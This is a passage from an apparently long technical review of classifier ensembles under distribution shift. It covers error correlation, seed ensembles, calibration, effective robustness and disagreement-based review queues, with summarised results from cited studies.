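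$$P\bigl(t \le W < \tfrac12\bigr) \;\ge\; P\bigl(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\bigr).$$

For five members, the condition sets three requirements. Images with exactly two members wrong must be at least as common as those with exactly three wrong, images with one or two wrong at least as common as those with three or four, and images with at most two wrong at least as common as those with three or more. Bax's worst case for voting, in which the wrong side always wins by a single vote, violates the condition.

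Besides the guarantee that a competent ensemble's vote is never worse than its average member, Theisen and colleagues prove bounds on the size of the improvement. For $K$ classes,

$$\frac{2(K-1)\,\mathrm{DER} - (3K-4)}{K} \;\le\; \mathrm{EIR} \;\le\; \mathrm{DER}.$$

The lower bound is $\mathrm{DER} - 1$ with two classes and $1.8\,\mathrm{DER} - 2.6$ with ten. The bound guarantees an improvement only if the DER exceeds 1 for two classes or about 1.44 for ten. The DER can never exceed 2, because at least one of two disagreeing members must be wrong.

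In their experiments, the EIR rose almost linearly with the DER, with a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings. Unfortunately for users of modern networks, the DER tended to be much lower, often below 1, for ensembles of interpolating networks, which have enough capacity to fit all their training images perfectly. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, every ensemble with a DER below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. Language models adapted to small text datasets also had a DER below 1 on every task.

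The competence condition held on most of the data that Theisen and colleagues examined, which included handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, film reviews and two small tables of chemical and medical data. The exceptions were two of seven language tasks, where the violations were slight and may be noise from small test sets. Under distribution shift, ensembles of five ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 satisfied the condition on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected version of the test set, and on a selection of corrupted versions.

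That result is encouraging, but it covers one architecture and tiny images, with members that differ only in their random initialization. The condition can fail under a harsh shift. Setting $t = 0$ shows that a competent ensemble must have a correct majority on at least half of the images. If fog makes most members wrong on 60% of the images, the ensemble is not competent and the theorem no longer applies, although a plurality vote might still do well if the errors are spread across different classes.

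### When disagreement grows but the ceiling falls

Suppose a shift doubles the average error from 0.30 to 0.60 and raises disagreement from 0.20 to 0.30:

| | Source data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Average member's error, $e$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Disagreement, $D$ | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| DER, the ceiling on relative improvement | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Lowest possible error of the vote, $e - D$ | 0.10 | 0.30 |

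The members' error has grown faster than their disagreement, so although they look more diverse, the vote can now remove at most half of the error, down from two thirds. In percentage points, however, the maximum reduction has risen from 20 to 30. A paper that reports gains in percentage points and one that reports relative gains could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same ensemble.

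The error correlation may be falling at the same time. If wrong members always choose the same wrong class, two members disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which gives

$$D = 2e(1-e)(1-c), \qquad \mathrm{DER} = 2(1-e)(1-c).$$

In the invented case, $c$ then falls from 0.52 to 0.38, but the DER still falls because the factor $1-e$ shrinks. Higher error lowers the ceiling unless the correlation drops enough to make up for it.

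Of the quantities discussed here, users can measure only disagreement without labels. If a team's networks disagree more and more in a new location, the team knows that something has changed. It can't tell from disagreement alone whether the vote is helping more or less, because it doesn't know the networks' average error.

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, refine the theory in several ways. They repair a technical flaw in the competence condition, which fails for an even number of members whenever exactly half are wrong on some images. A fixed rule for breaking ties, together with a slightly weaker condition, restores the guarantee. They also introduce polarization,

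$$\eta = \frac{P(W > 1/2)}{\mathbb{E}[W^2]},$$

the share of images on which most members are wrong, divided by the probability that two random members are both wrong. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 4, and competence keeps it at 2 or below. In their experiments nearly all ensembles of interpolating networks stayed below 4/3, whatever the architecture or training settings, and they conjecture that this holds for most such ensembles.

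If wrong members always choose the same class, the bound becomes

$$\text{vote's error} \;\le\; \eta\,\bigl(e - \tfrac{D}{2}\bigr),$$

with an extra term when wrong answers scatter. Putting $\eta = 4/3$ into the invented case gives at most 0.267 on source data, a guaranteed improvement on the average member's 0.30. On shifted data it gives at most 0.60, which is just the average member's error. The shift has lowered the ceiling on relative improvement and removed the guaranteed gain altogether.

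The value of 4/3 is the least certain part of the argument. Kim and colleagues found much the same polarization on CIFAR-10.1 as on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but that is only one shifted test set. They also report that values above 4/3 are common for classifiers that perform poorly, and a severe shift makes even a well-trained classifier perform poorly.

Their most practical result is a way to predict the error of a larger vote from measurements on three networks. This works because the expected disagreement of $N$ members is roughly $(1 - 1/N)$ times a fixed limit. The predictions were close to the actual errors in all five settings shown, including CIFAR-10.1. They require labels for the data in question, so predictions made on source data do not apply to shifted data.

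### How large the correlation is in practice

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test...*, measured error correlation directly, motivated by safety testing. If two perception systems each fail with a small probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $c$, both fail with probability of about $cp + p^2$. The car is in danger only when both fail. With $p$ at one in 10,000, independent systems would fail together once in 100 million cases. At $c = 0.5$ they fail together about once in 20,000, so the second system only halves the risk.

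Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small convolutional networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. They tested all eight combinations of same or different training images, architecture, and scheme for setting the starting weights, and repeated each ten times. The experiments did not involve driving or shifted data.

| Training images of the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, CIFAR-10 |
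|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initialization scheme had almost no effect on the correlation. The architectures differed by only one layer, however, so this is weak evidence about combining, for instance, a convolutional network with a transformer. Training on separate images did lower the correlation, but those networks were also less accurate (about 66% on CIFAR-10, against 72%), which may explain part of the drop. Even at a correlation of 0.65, an unlimited number of ensemble members would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes.

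They then tried to make the networks' mistakes less correlated by penalizing them during training for repeating each other's mistakes. On the letters, a very heavy penalty brought the correlation below 0.3 but cut the average accuracy from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5% to almost 94.5%. Low correlation is easy to get from bad classifiers, and it isn't worth such a large loss of accuracy.

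Giving each network different information worked much better. Gottschalk and colleagues showed each of five networks a flat projection of three-dimensional digit models from a different angle. The average correlation was 0.24, without any penalty. The networks were 70% to 82% accurate individually, and summing their probabilities raised accuracy to 89%. Five networks that all saw the same letters had a correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%. The two gains are not strictly comparable because the letters left less room for improvement, but the result suggests that adding a second camera angle or sensor helps more than adding a second network on the same picture.

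Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, tested much larger differences in training. They collected 82 models and paired a standard ResNet-50 with others that differed from it in increasingly fundamental ways. For their main comparison, they kept only models with an ImageNet accuracy of 74% to 78%. This control matters because a much weaker model would disagree with the ResNet-50 more simply by being wrong more often. They measured error inconsistency, the share of images on which exactly one of the two models is right.

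| What differs from the ResNet-50 | Error inconsistency | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 0.085 | 77.3% |
| Training settings | 0.085–0.113 | 76.7–77.5% |
| Architecture | 0.103–0.147 | 77.5–79.7% |
| Training method, same images | 0.125–0.128 | 77.9–78.4% |
| Training data | 0.125–0.230 | 79.7–83.4% |

The highest values came from ALIGN and CLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions from the web and were not trained on ImageNet's labels. They differ from the ResNet-50 in training method and architecture as well as data, so the values in the last row can't be attributed to data alone. The ranges also overlap, since a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, which counts as a change of architecture, had a higher inconsistency than either model trained by a different method. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply larger shares than those in the table, so the general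 order is more reliable than the exact values.

Averaging also resolved disagreements better in pairs of models that differed more. When exactly one model in such a pair was right, it was more often the more confident one, so the average tended to match its answer. For example, a CLIP model was stronger on man-made objects and the ResNet-50 on animals and plants, and each was more confident where it was stronger. Models that differed only in their random start did not specialise in this way. This favours averaging over voting, at least on the ordinary ImageNet images that all these tests used. The tests did not measure whether the specialisation survives a distribution shift.

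More recent measurements suggest that large pretrained models make correlated errors even when they come from different developers. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 vision-language models from eight families on questions about pictures. On the main benchmark, the error correlation averaged 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. With the average over all pairs, the formula above makes the 17 models equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes. Bugaud uses a different measure, based on how the variation spreads over the components of the correlation matrix, and gets 2.9 on this benchmark and between 2.5 and 3.6 across three benchmarks.

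A vote weighted by accuracy reached 86.7% on the main benchmark, a modest gain over the best single model's 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Five of the 17 models came from one family. When Bugaud combined each family's answers into one before voting across families, with more weight for stronger families, accuracy rose to 87.2%. The same change lowered accuracy on a benchmark that requires reading text in pictures, because the largest family was also the best at reading.

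*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of tests and 60% on another, about double the chance rate or more. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, so better models may not solve the problem of shared mistakes. The study covered text models, and only a similar study of image classifiers would show whether the pattern carries over.

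### Whether shift raises or lowers the correlation

None of these measurements compares the error correlation of the same image models on source and shifted data, so they do not show whether it rises or falls under shift. *LAION-C* uses strongly altered images, but it compares models with people. Error consistency between the two ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, so even a human and a network tend to fail on some of the same images.

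Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the unshifted test images into eight equal groups by how uncertain the two networks were. In the most certain groups, the correlation was close to 1, since two very confident networks nearly always give the same answer. In the least certain group of CIFAR-10 images, it was between 0.23 and 0.36. This hints that a shift might lower the correlation if it makes networks less certain, but would keep it high if it leaves them confident and wrong. Networks often stay too confident under corruption, as the calibration results showed.

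Whether a shift raises or lowers the correlation probably depends on how it changes the spread of difficulty across images. In the earlier test set with an easy and a hard half, the correlation was 0.30. If heavy blur makes every image as hard as those in the hard half, each member errs on 55% of the images, but the correlation drops to zero because all the images are equally hard. If instead the easy half stays easy while the other half loses the one cue that every network relied on, and members are wrong there 95% of the time, the correlation rises to 0.81.

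A lower correlation doesn't necessarily make voting more accurate. With two classes, a vote of five members under the blur is right on 41% of the images, while a single member is right on 45%. Voting lowers accuracy here because member accuracy is below one half on every image. In the other case, where the correlation is 0.81, the vote and the single member are both right on 50%.

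## Classifiers that differ only in their random seed, tested on shifted images

Networks that differ only in their random seed are the easiest ensemble members to produce, because a team only has to run its existing training script several times. But they make very similar mistakes, so they seem poorly suited to an ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) turned these repeated training runs into a standard method that researchers still use as a baseline.

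### The recipe

Each of the $M$ networks starts from its own random weights and trains on the full training set in its own random order. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, such as log loss or the Brier score, so its expected value is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities, and the suggested default is five members. An optional step adds images with small adversarial perturbations to the training data, but its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew, and later studies generally leave it out.

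Older ensembles of decision trees usually train each member on a random resample of the data, drawing $N$ images with replacement from a set of $N$. A given image has a $(1-1/N)^N$, or about 37%, chance of never being drawn, so each member sees only about 63% of the distinct images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their networks worse. Neural networks do not need it, because different random starts already lead them to different solutions.

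On the ordinary ImageNet test images, the gains from adding members looked like this:

| Members | Error rate | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

Mattei and Garreau's formula, a fixed limit plus $V/M$, reproduces the Brier score in every row to within 0.001 when the limit is 0.270 and the variance $V$ is 0.047. Doubling the ensemble from five members to ten therefore lowered the score only slightly, and an infinite ensemble would lower it by only about another 0.005.

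The paper tested networks on images from classes they had never learned. Networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on letters, and networks trained on dogs were tested on other ImageNet categories. None of the classes a network can choose from is correct for such an image, so the tests measured only whether predictions became less certain. They did, and more so in larger ensembles. This helps detect images from unknown classes, but it does not show whether an ensemble still recognizes familiar classes under changed conditions, such as a dog in fog.

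### Ten networks on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) established seed ensembles as the strongest baseline under shift. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 types of corruption at five levels of intensity, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared a ten-member ensemble with methods including a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, and dropout averaged over 128 passes through one network.

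Every method lost accuracy and calibration as the corruption grew. The ensemble kept the highest accuracy. Its calibration was about as good as that of the other methods under mild corruption and better under strong corruption. In the table, the upper quartile is the value that the worst quarter of the corrupted versions exceeded:

| | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
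|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score, median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, Brier score, median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration error, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, calibration error, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |

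Convexity guarantees that the ensemble has a better Brier score than its average member, so the informative result is the size of the gain, which was about 30% on CIFAR-10 but only 9% on ImageNet. The calibration results are more impressive because they had no such guarantee. They also confirm the suspicion that a temperature fitted on source data is unreliable on shifted data. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did nearly as well as the ensemble at the median but much worse in the upper quartile.

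The ranking did not hold on handwritten digits. A variational network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight, was the least accurate method on unshifted digits but had the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or displaced. But Ovadia and colleagues could not get that method to work well on ImageNet. They also tried ensembles of up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that five gave most of the benefit.

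In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, a single ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 55.8% on the most severely corrupted images. The ensemble reached 95.2% and 57.5%, gains of 1.1 and 1.7 points. It removed 19% of a single network's errors on the uncorrupted images but only 4% on the corrupted ones. Corruption lowered accuracy by 38.3 points for a single network and 37.7 points for the ensemble.

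Comparing the ensemble with its average member is fairer here than for most ensembles, because networks trained with the same recipe have similar accuracy. The paper gives a spread of 0.8 points for single networks on the corrupted images. If that is a standard deviation, the best of five would typically reach about 56.7%, still slightly below the ensemble. A user who picked the member with the highest accuracy on source data would probably do worse than that, because small differences between seeds on source data are largely noise.

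### Why averaging lowers confidence

Averaging mainly improves calibration by making predictions less confident. An ensemble's confidence is the largest of the averaged class probabilities, and this can never exceed the average of the members' own confidences:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_k^{(i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \max_k p_k^{(i)}.$$

The ensemble's confidence equals the average confidence of its members if they all rank the same class first, and is lower otherwise. Shift makes members disagree more often, so the reduction in confidence tends to grow when overconfidence becomes a problem.

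Under severe corruption, the expected calibration error was 0.323 for a single ResNet-18 and 0.206 for the ensemble. If both were overconfident at every level of confidence, this error equals mean confidence minus accuracy, so mean confidence must have been about 88% for the single network and 78% for the ensemble. On that assumption, lower confidence accounts for 10 points of the 11.7-point improvement in calibration, and higher accuracy accounts for the other 1.7.

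Lower confidence worsens calibration when the members are already well calibrated. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence. If the ensemble is right 84% of the time and its mean confidence falls to 76%, it is underconfident by 8 points. This may explain why published results seem to conflict. Roschewitz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Seligmann and colleagues in which ensembling improved robustness under shift more than any single Bayesian calibration method. They also cite Rahaman and Thiery, who found in 2021 that seed ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members, and Wu and Gales, who showed in the same year why calibrated members need not produce a calibrated average.

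The 2019 results may not hold for newer networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current-generation image models are underconfident on source data. Shift raises their confidence relative to their accuracy, which partly cancels the original error, so their calibration stays stable or even improves on corrupted images. Averaging such models would lower their confidence further, which would worsen calibration on source data and perhaps under mild shift too. A team that combines them should recheck calibration after averaging.

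### Ensembles on the same line as single networks

Comparing an ensemble only with its members is a weak test, because a larger single network would normally outperform them too. Ovadia and colleagues therefore tested CIFAR-10 networks with twice as many filters per layer. Under medium and strong corruption, these were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the ordinary networks, which suggested that the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone. However, the wider networks had only about four times as many weights as the ordinary ones, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many.

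Abe and colleagues tested the question on a far larger collection of networks. They took 137 CIFAR-10 networks with 32 architectures and 78 ImageNet networks with 78 architectures from earlier studies. For each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, they added a set of five networks that differed only in their random seed. Leaving out one network at a time gave five ensembles of four from each set.

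There were three kinds of shifted data. The first was re-collected test sets, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The second was CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but contains shrunken images from ImageNet. The third was corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The ensembles did better than their members on shifted data, as expected. But Abe and colleagues plotted error on source data against error on shifted data and found that the ensembles lay on the same line as the single networks. The ensembles therefore had no effective robustness, meaning that each did about as well under shift as any single network with the same source accuracy.

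The evidence is strongest for ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Across 274 ensembles and 93 single networks, source error explained more than 99% of the variation in shifted error within each group, and the two fitted lines were nearly the same. For CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, source error explained only 85% to 88% of the variation, so a small advantage for ensembles could go unnoticed. Under the most severe corruptions, even the single networks did not fall along a clear line, but the ensembles were scattered over the same range.

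The results were the same for log loss and the Brier score, but the evidence is weaker for calibration. Expected calibration error on source data barely predicts calibration error on shifted data, even for single networks, so there is no line from which to measure effective robustness. Abe and colleagues therefore used a squared version of the measure. This worked tolerably on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet a line accounted for only about a tenth of the variation because the architectures fell into two groups. One exception they report to the general result is that, on CIFAR-10.1, ensembles had somewhat lower calibration error than single networks with the same calibration error on source data.

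### One wide network in place of four

Abe and colleagues then compared particular ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy. WideResNet-18-4 and WideResNet-18-2 are residual networks with extra-wide layers, and the other networks have ordinary architectures.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Shifted test set | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 86.1% (CIFAR-10.1) | 8.2 |
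| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 86.3% (CIFAR-10.1) | 8.0 |
| Ensemble of VGG-11 | 93.4% | 67.9% (CINIC-10) | 25.6 |
| Ensemble of GoogLeNet | 93.7% | 69.1% (CINIC-10) | 24.6 |
| One WideResNet-18-4 | 94.3% | 68.8% (CINIC-10) | 25.5 |
| One WideResNet-18-2 | 93.9% | 68.6% (CINIC-10) | 25.3 |

Using four networks instead of one hardly changes the size of the drop, which depends almost entirely on the test set.

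The ensemble of four ResNet-18s and the wide network were equally accurate, and they mostly helped with the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each model improved the Brier score over a single ResNet-18, image by image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1.

Some of the 0.81 correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same network's score and can both be large on an image that network got badly wrong. The controls matter more than this correlation. Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with another single network of similar accuracy, and then the wide network with another ensemble. A statistical test found no significant difference in the pattern of improvements. Such a test can miss small differences, but it does rule out ensembles fixing an obviously different set of mistakes.

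Mixing architectures did not change the result. Abe and colleagues grouped their networks by source accuracy and drew four at random from each group, so the members of an ensemble had similar accuracy but often different architectures. These mixed ensembles fell on the same line. So did several methods that imitate an ensemble with a single network to save compute, including dropout. However, the members of each ensemble had all learned the same task from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so this experiment does not show what happens when the training data differ.

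### What the members' disagreement measures

The usual explanation for the robustness of ensembles is that members agree on familiar images, where the training data constrain them, and diverge on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues tested this with a measure of uncertainty, $U(f) = 1 - \sum_k f_k^2$, which is 0 for a completely certain prediction and 0.9 for ten equally likely classes. An ensemble's uncertainty is the sum of two parts:

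$$U(\bar f) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i U(f_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert^2 .$$

The term to the left of the plus sign is the members' average uncertainty, and the term to the right is the disagreement between them. In the earlier two-class example, where two members give the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each member's uncertainty is 0.18, the disagreement is 0.32, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50. The ensemble's uncertainty is also 0.50 when both members give each class a probability of 0.5, but the disagreement is then zero.

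Ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but individual members were also less certain on them. When Abe and colleagues compared source and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the disagreement was nearly the same. Across ten CIFAR-10 ensembles and three ImageNet ensembles, the difference was usually no more than a few percent or not statistically significant. Larger differences occurred occasionally, for instance for one architecture under the strongest Gaussian noise, but without a consistent pattern.

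Abe and colleagues give an example of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty they can calculate exactly, that becomes more uncertain away from its training data even after they control for noise in the labels. In seed ensembles, however, disagreement between members adds little information about shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

### What remains of the case for seed ensembles

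The results refute the claim that diversity among separately trained networks protects against shift in a way that a single network cannot. But a team with five trained networks and no better single network will still usually get higher accuracy under shift by averaging the five than by deploying one of them.

Abe and colleagues regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network on both source and shifted data without having to understand its inner workings. They point out that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward, and they think the choice between an ensemble and a single network should depend on practical matters such as the budget for parameters and computation. But they call it dangerous to assume that an ensemble solves the robustness problems of single networks.

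This also partly reconciles the findings of Abe and colleagues with those of Ovadia and colleagues. Abe and colleagues looked for single networks that matched an ensemble and found some, while Ovadia and colleagues widened one particular network and found that it did not match. Both can be right, because some larger network may match the ensemble even if the one made by doubling the filters does not.

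The larger network may also need more memory and compute than the ensemble. If the 4 in WideResNet-18-4 means four times as many channels per layer as in the ResNet-18, the larger network has about sixteen times the weights of one ResNet-18, while the ensemble has four times as many.

### New hospitals and scanners

Hospitals want to know how a model will perform on another hospital's scans, which is less convenient to test than performance on corrupted photographs or re-collected test sets. In *Shifts 2.0*, Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2022) tested seed ensembles on this kind of change, using the task of marking multiple sclerosis lesions in three-dimensional MRI scans of the brain. The model classifies each voxel, a small cube of tissue, as lesion or not, so the task is still classification, with a very large number of answers per scan.

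Malinin and colleagues trained five networks on only 33 scans from four places in France and the Netherlands, then averaged their voxel probabilities. The shifted data were 25 scans from Ljubljana and 74 from Lausanne, from a scanner model absent from the training data. They ran the experiment with U-Net, a common convolutional design for medical images, and with UNETR, which is partly a transformer. They scored the predictions with a version of the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true lesions divided by their combined size. This version is adjusted so that patients with more lesion tissue do not automatically score higher.

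| | Average single network | Ensemble of five | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, training hospitals | 67.6% | 68.9% | 1.3 |
| U-Net, Ljubljana | 49.3% | 50.9% | 1.5 |
| U-Net, Lausanne | 55.8% | 57.5% | 1.7 |
| UNETR, training hospitals | 69.3% | 71.4% | 2.1 |
| UNETR, Ljubljana | 51.6% | 53.5% | 1.9 |
| UNETR, Lausanne | 56.8% | 59.5% | 2.7 |

The ensembles helped in every row, but the gains were small compared with the losses from changing hospitals. The average UNETR scored 12.5 points lower in Lausanne, and combining five of them recovered 2.7 points. In Ljubljana the loss was 17.7 points and the recovery 1.9. The gains were about as large at the new hospitals as at the old ones. The results of Abe and colleagues would suggest this, although two architectures are too few to fit a line relating source performance to performance under shift.

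Some of the loss may be impossible for any ensemble to recover. The hospitals differ in their guidelines for marking lesions as well as in their scanners, so some of the "errors" in Lausanne could be disagreements about where a lesion ends. The ensemble is also compared only with its average member. Networks trained on 33 scans may vary more than networks trained on 50,000 photographs, in which case the best of the five could be close to the ensemble or ahead of it.

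Averaging did not always help. Malinin and colleagues also trained U-Nets with dropout and averaged five passes through each one with dropout switched on. In Lausanne, the Dice score fell from 54.4% for the single networks to 50.1% for these dropout ensembles. The convexity guarantee does not apply to the Dice score, which depends on which voxels cross a threshold and not on the probabilities themselves.

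### How many members a severe shift requires

Five members were enough for most of the gain on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but other data may require more. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) covers sleep scoring, in which a network assigns sleep stages to recorded body signals. The study trained 20 networks per architecture from different random starts and drew 100 random ensembles of each size from them. The benefit of adding members became small only beyond about ten. The study chose this size using validation data, though, and an ensemble large enough for source data may be too small for shifted data.

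Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly (2026), in *Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift*, prove that this can happen for a much simpler type of model. Covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. Each member cuts the input space into cells at random, without looking at the training data. To predict a number at a point $x$, the ensemble takes the cell $Z_x^m$ that contains $x$ in each member $m$ and averages the labels $Y_i$ of all the training points $X_i$ in those cells:

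$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_{m}\sum_{i} Y_i\,\mathbf{1}[X_i \in Z_x^m]}{\sum_{m}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[X_i \in Z_x^m]} .$$

Members whose cells contain more training points have more influence, and members with empty cells have none, whereas an ordinary average of predictions weights all members equally.

The difficulty under covariate shift is that a test point may lie where training points are scarce, so that the local average rests on very few labels and is mostly noise. Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly measure this scarcity by

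$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\nu\bigl(\bigcup_{m} Z_X^m\bigr)}\right],$$

where $X$ is a random test point and $\nu$ gives the share of the training distribution in a region. The measure is large when the cells around a typical test point cover few training data. Adding a member can only enlarge the combined region, so the measure never rises with ensemble size.

The main example has one input between 0 and 1. Test points are spread evenly, while training points have density $(\alpha+1)x^{\alpha}$, so they are rare near 0. With $\alpha = 2$, the lowest tenth of the range contains 10% of the test points but only 0.1% of the training points. A larger $\alpha$ means a more severe shift. The scarcity measure is infinite if the ensemble has $\alpha$ members or fewer. With at least $\alpha + 2$ members (four when $\alpha = 2$), the expected squared error falls with the amount of training data at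 the best rate any method can guarantee.

This happens because random cells are sometimes tiny. The chance that one cell ends within a small distance $t$ of the test point is roughly proportional to $t$, and the chance that all $M$ independent cells do is roughly proportional to $t^M$. Adding members makes it very unlikely that all the cells miss the few training points nearby. An infinite value means only that this way of proving a guarantee fails, and the actual error can still be finite.

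Even at the best rate, the ensemble's error shrinks more slowly than it would without the shift, because averaging can't make up for missing data. For a Lipschitz function (one without sudden jumps) and $\alpha = 2$, the squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$ for $n$ training points, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ when the training and test distributions match. Halving the squared error therefore takes four times as much data instead of 2.8 times.

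This result applies to models that predict numbers and choose their cells independently of the training data. Neural networks do not choose cells this way, so the result is not a theorem about image classifiers. The theory also requires that test inputs fall only where training inputs can occur. Foggy images violate that condition for a network trained without fog, and in practice so do scanner images of a new kind. Averaging also does not correct a mistake that all the members share, because its benefit comes entirely from reducing random noise.

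This example parallels the work of Abe and colleagues. A single model that averages all the training labels within a fixed distance of the test point reaches the same optimal rate as the ensemble. The ensemble corrects a weakness of random cells that a well-chosen single model does not have.

### Disagreement as a warning

A seed ensemble might still be worth using to show which of its answers need checking. A reviewer who can look at only one image in ten wants the errors ranked first. Images can be ranked by the entropy of the averaged prediction, $H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k$, which is high when no class clearly leads. They can also be ranked by disagreement between members, commonly measured as $H(\bar p)$ minus the average of the members' own entropies.

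Entropy and disagreement can rank videos in opposite orders. Suppose three members all give a video a 50% probability of being fake. The entropy is at its maximum of 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, although the ensemble's prediction favors neither answer. Suppose the members give another video probabilities of 99%, 99% and 60%. The entropy is only 0.40, but the disagreement is 0.14, so a queue ordered by disagreement puts this video first even though the ensemble's prediction is probably right.

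Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, compared disagreement and entropy as ways to order cases for review, using simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members. In their model, 40% of the cases come from a shifted regime where the members' outputs scatter one to six times as widely as in the ordinary regime. They kept the ensemble's answers fixed and changed only the review order. When reviewers checked 10% of the cases, they caught fewer errors using disagreement than using entropy in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

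More members made disagreement a worse guide. At the widest scatter, its deficit grew from 13 points with three members to 57 points with fifty. Bernardino and Aparicio prove a related result for ensembles that average logits: once the average is known, learning how widely the members scatter can change the probability of an error by at most

$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2},$$

where $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ are the scatter in the ordinary and shifted regimes and $s$ is the size of the ambiguity that all members share. With the values from the widest-scatter simulations, the limit is 97 percentage points for three members, which is hardly a limit at all, but only 6 points for fifty. A large ensemble measures its own disagreement precisely, but its average has already removed most of the noise that made disagreement informative.

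These are simulations with bell-shaped noise, not trained networks. The finding does fit what Abe and colleagues observed in real networks, where disagreement mostly followed the members' own uncertainty. In the lesion study, Malinin and colleagues found that disagreement within ensembles identified errors much better than entropy did for single networks. That comparison changes both the model and the measure, so it does not show that disagreement works better than the entropy of the same ensemble.

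For a seed ensemble, the entropy of the averaged prediction is a better default than disagreement between members for choosing which images to check. Neither measure flags errors that the members all make confidently. If all five networks are 99% sure that a boat on a trailer is a truck, the entropy is low and the disagreement is close to zero, so the image will be among the last to be checked.

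## Classifiers trained on different data or by different methods

Five networks trained on the same photographs with the same recipe will probably all misclassify the boat on its trailer. A network trained on other photographs, or on the same ones in another form, might get it right. The main argument for mixed ensembles, whose members differ in more than their random seed, is that the members may rely on different cues.

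Researchers call a feature invariant if it predicts the label wherever a picture was taken, as an animal's shape does, and spurious if it predicts the label only in the training data, as the grass under most cows does. Networks learn both kinds because both reduce the training loss.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that averaging helps when the members rely on different spurious features. In their example, all the dogs in the training pictures are black and stand on a floor, the cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and the camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model relies on shape and background, another on shape and fur. Both are right on pictures like these. Then a brown dog appears on grass:

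| Output for the brown dog on grass | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

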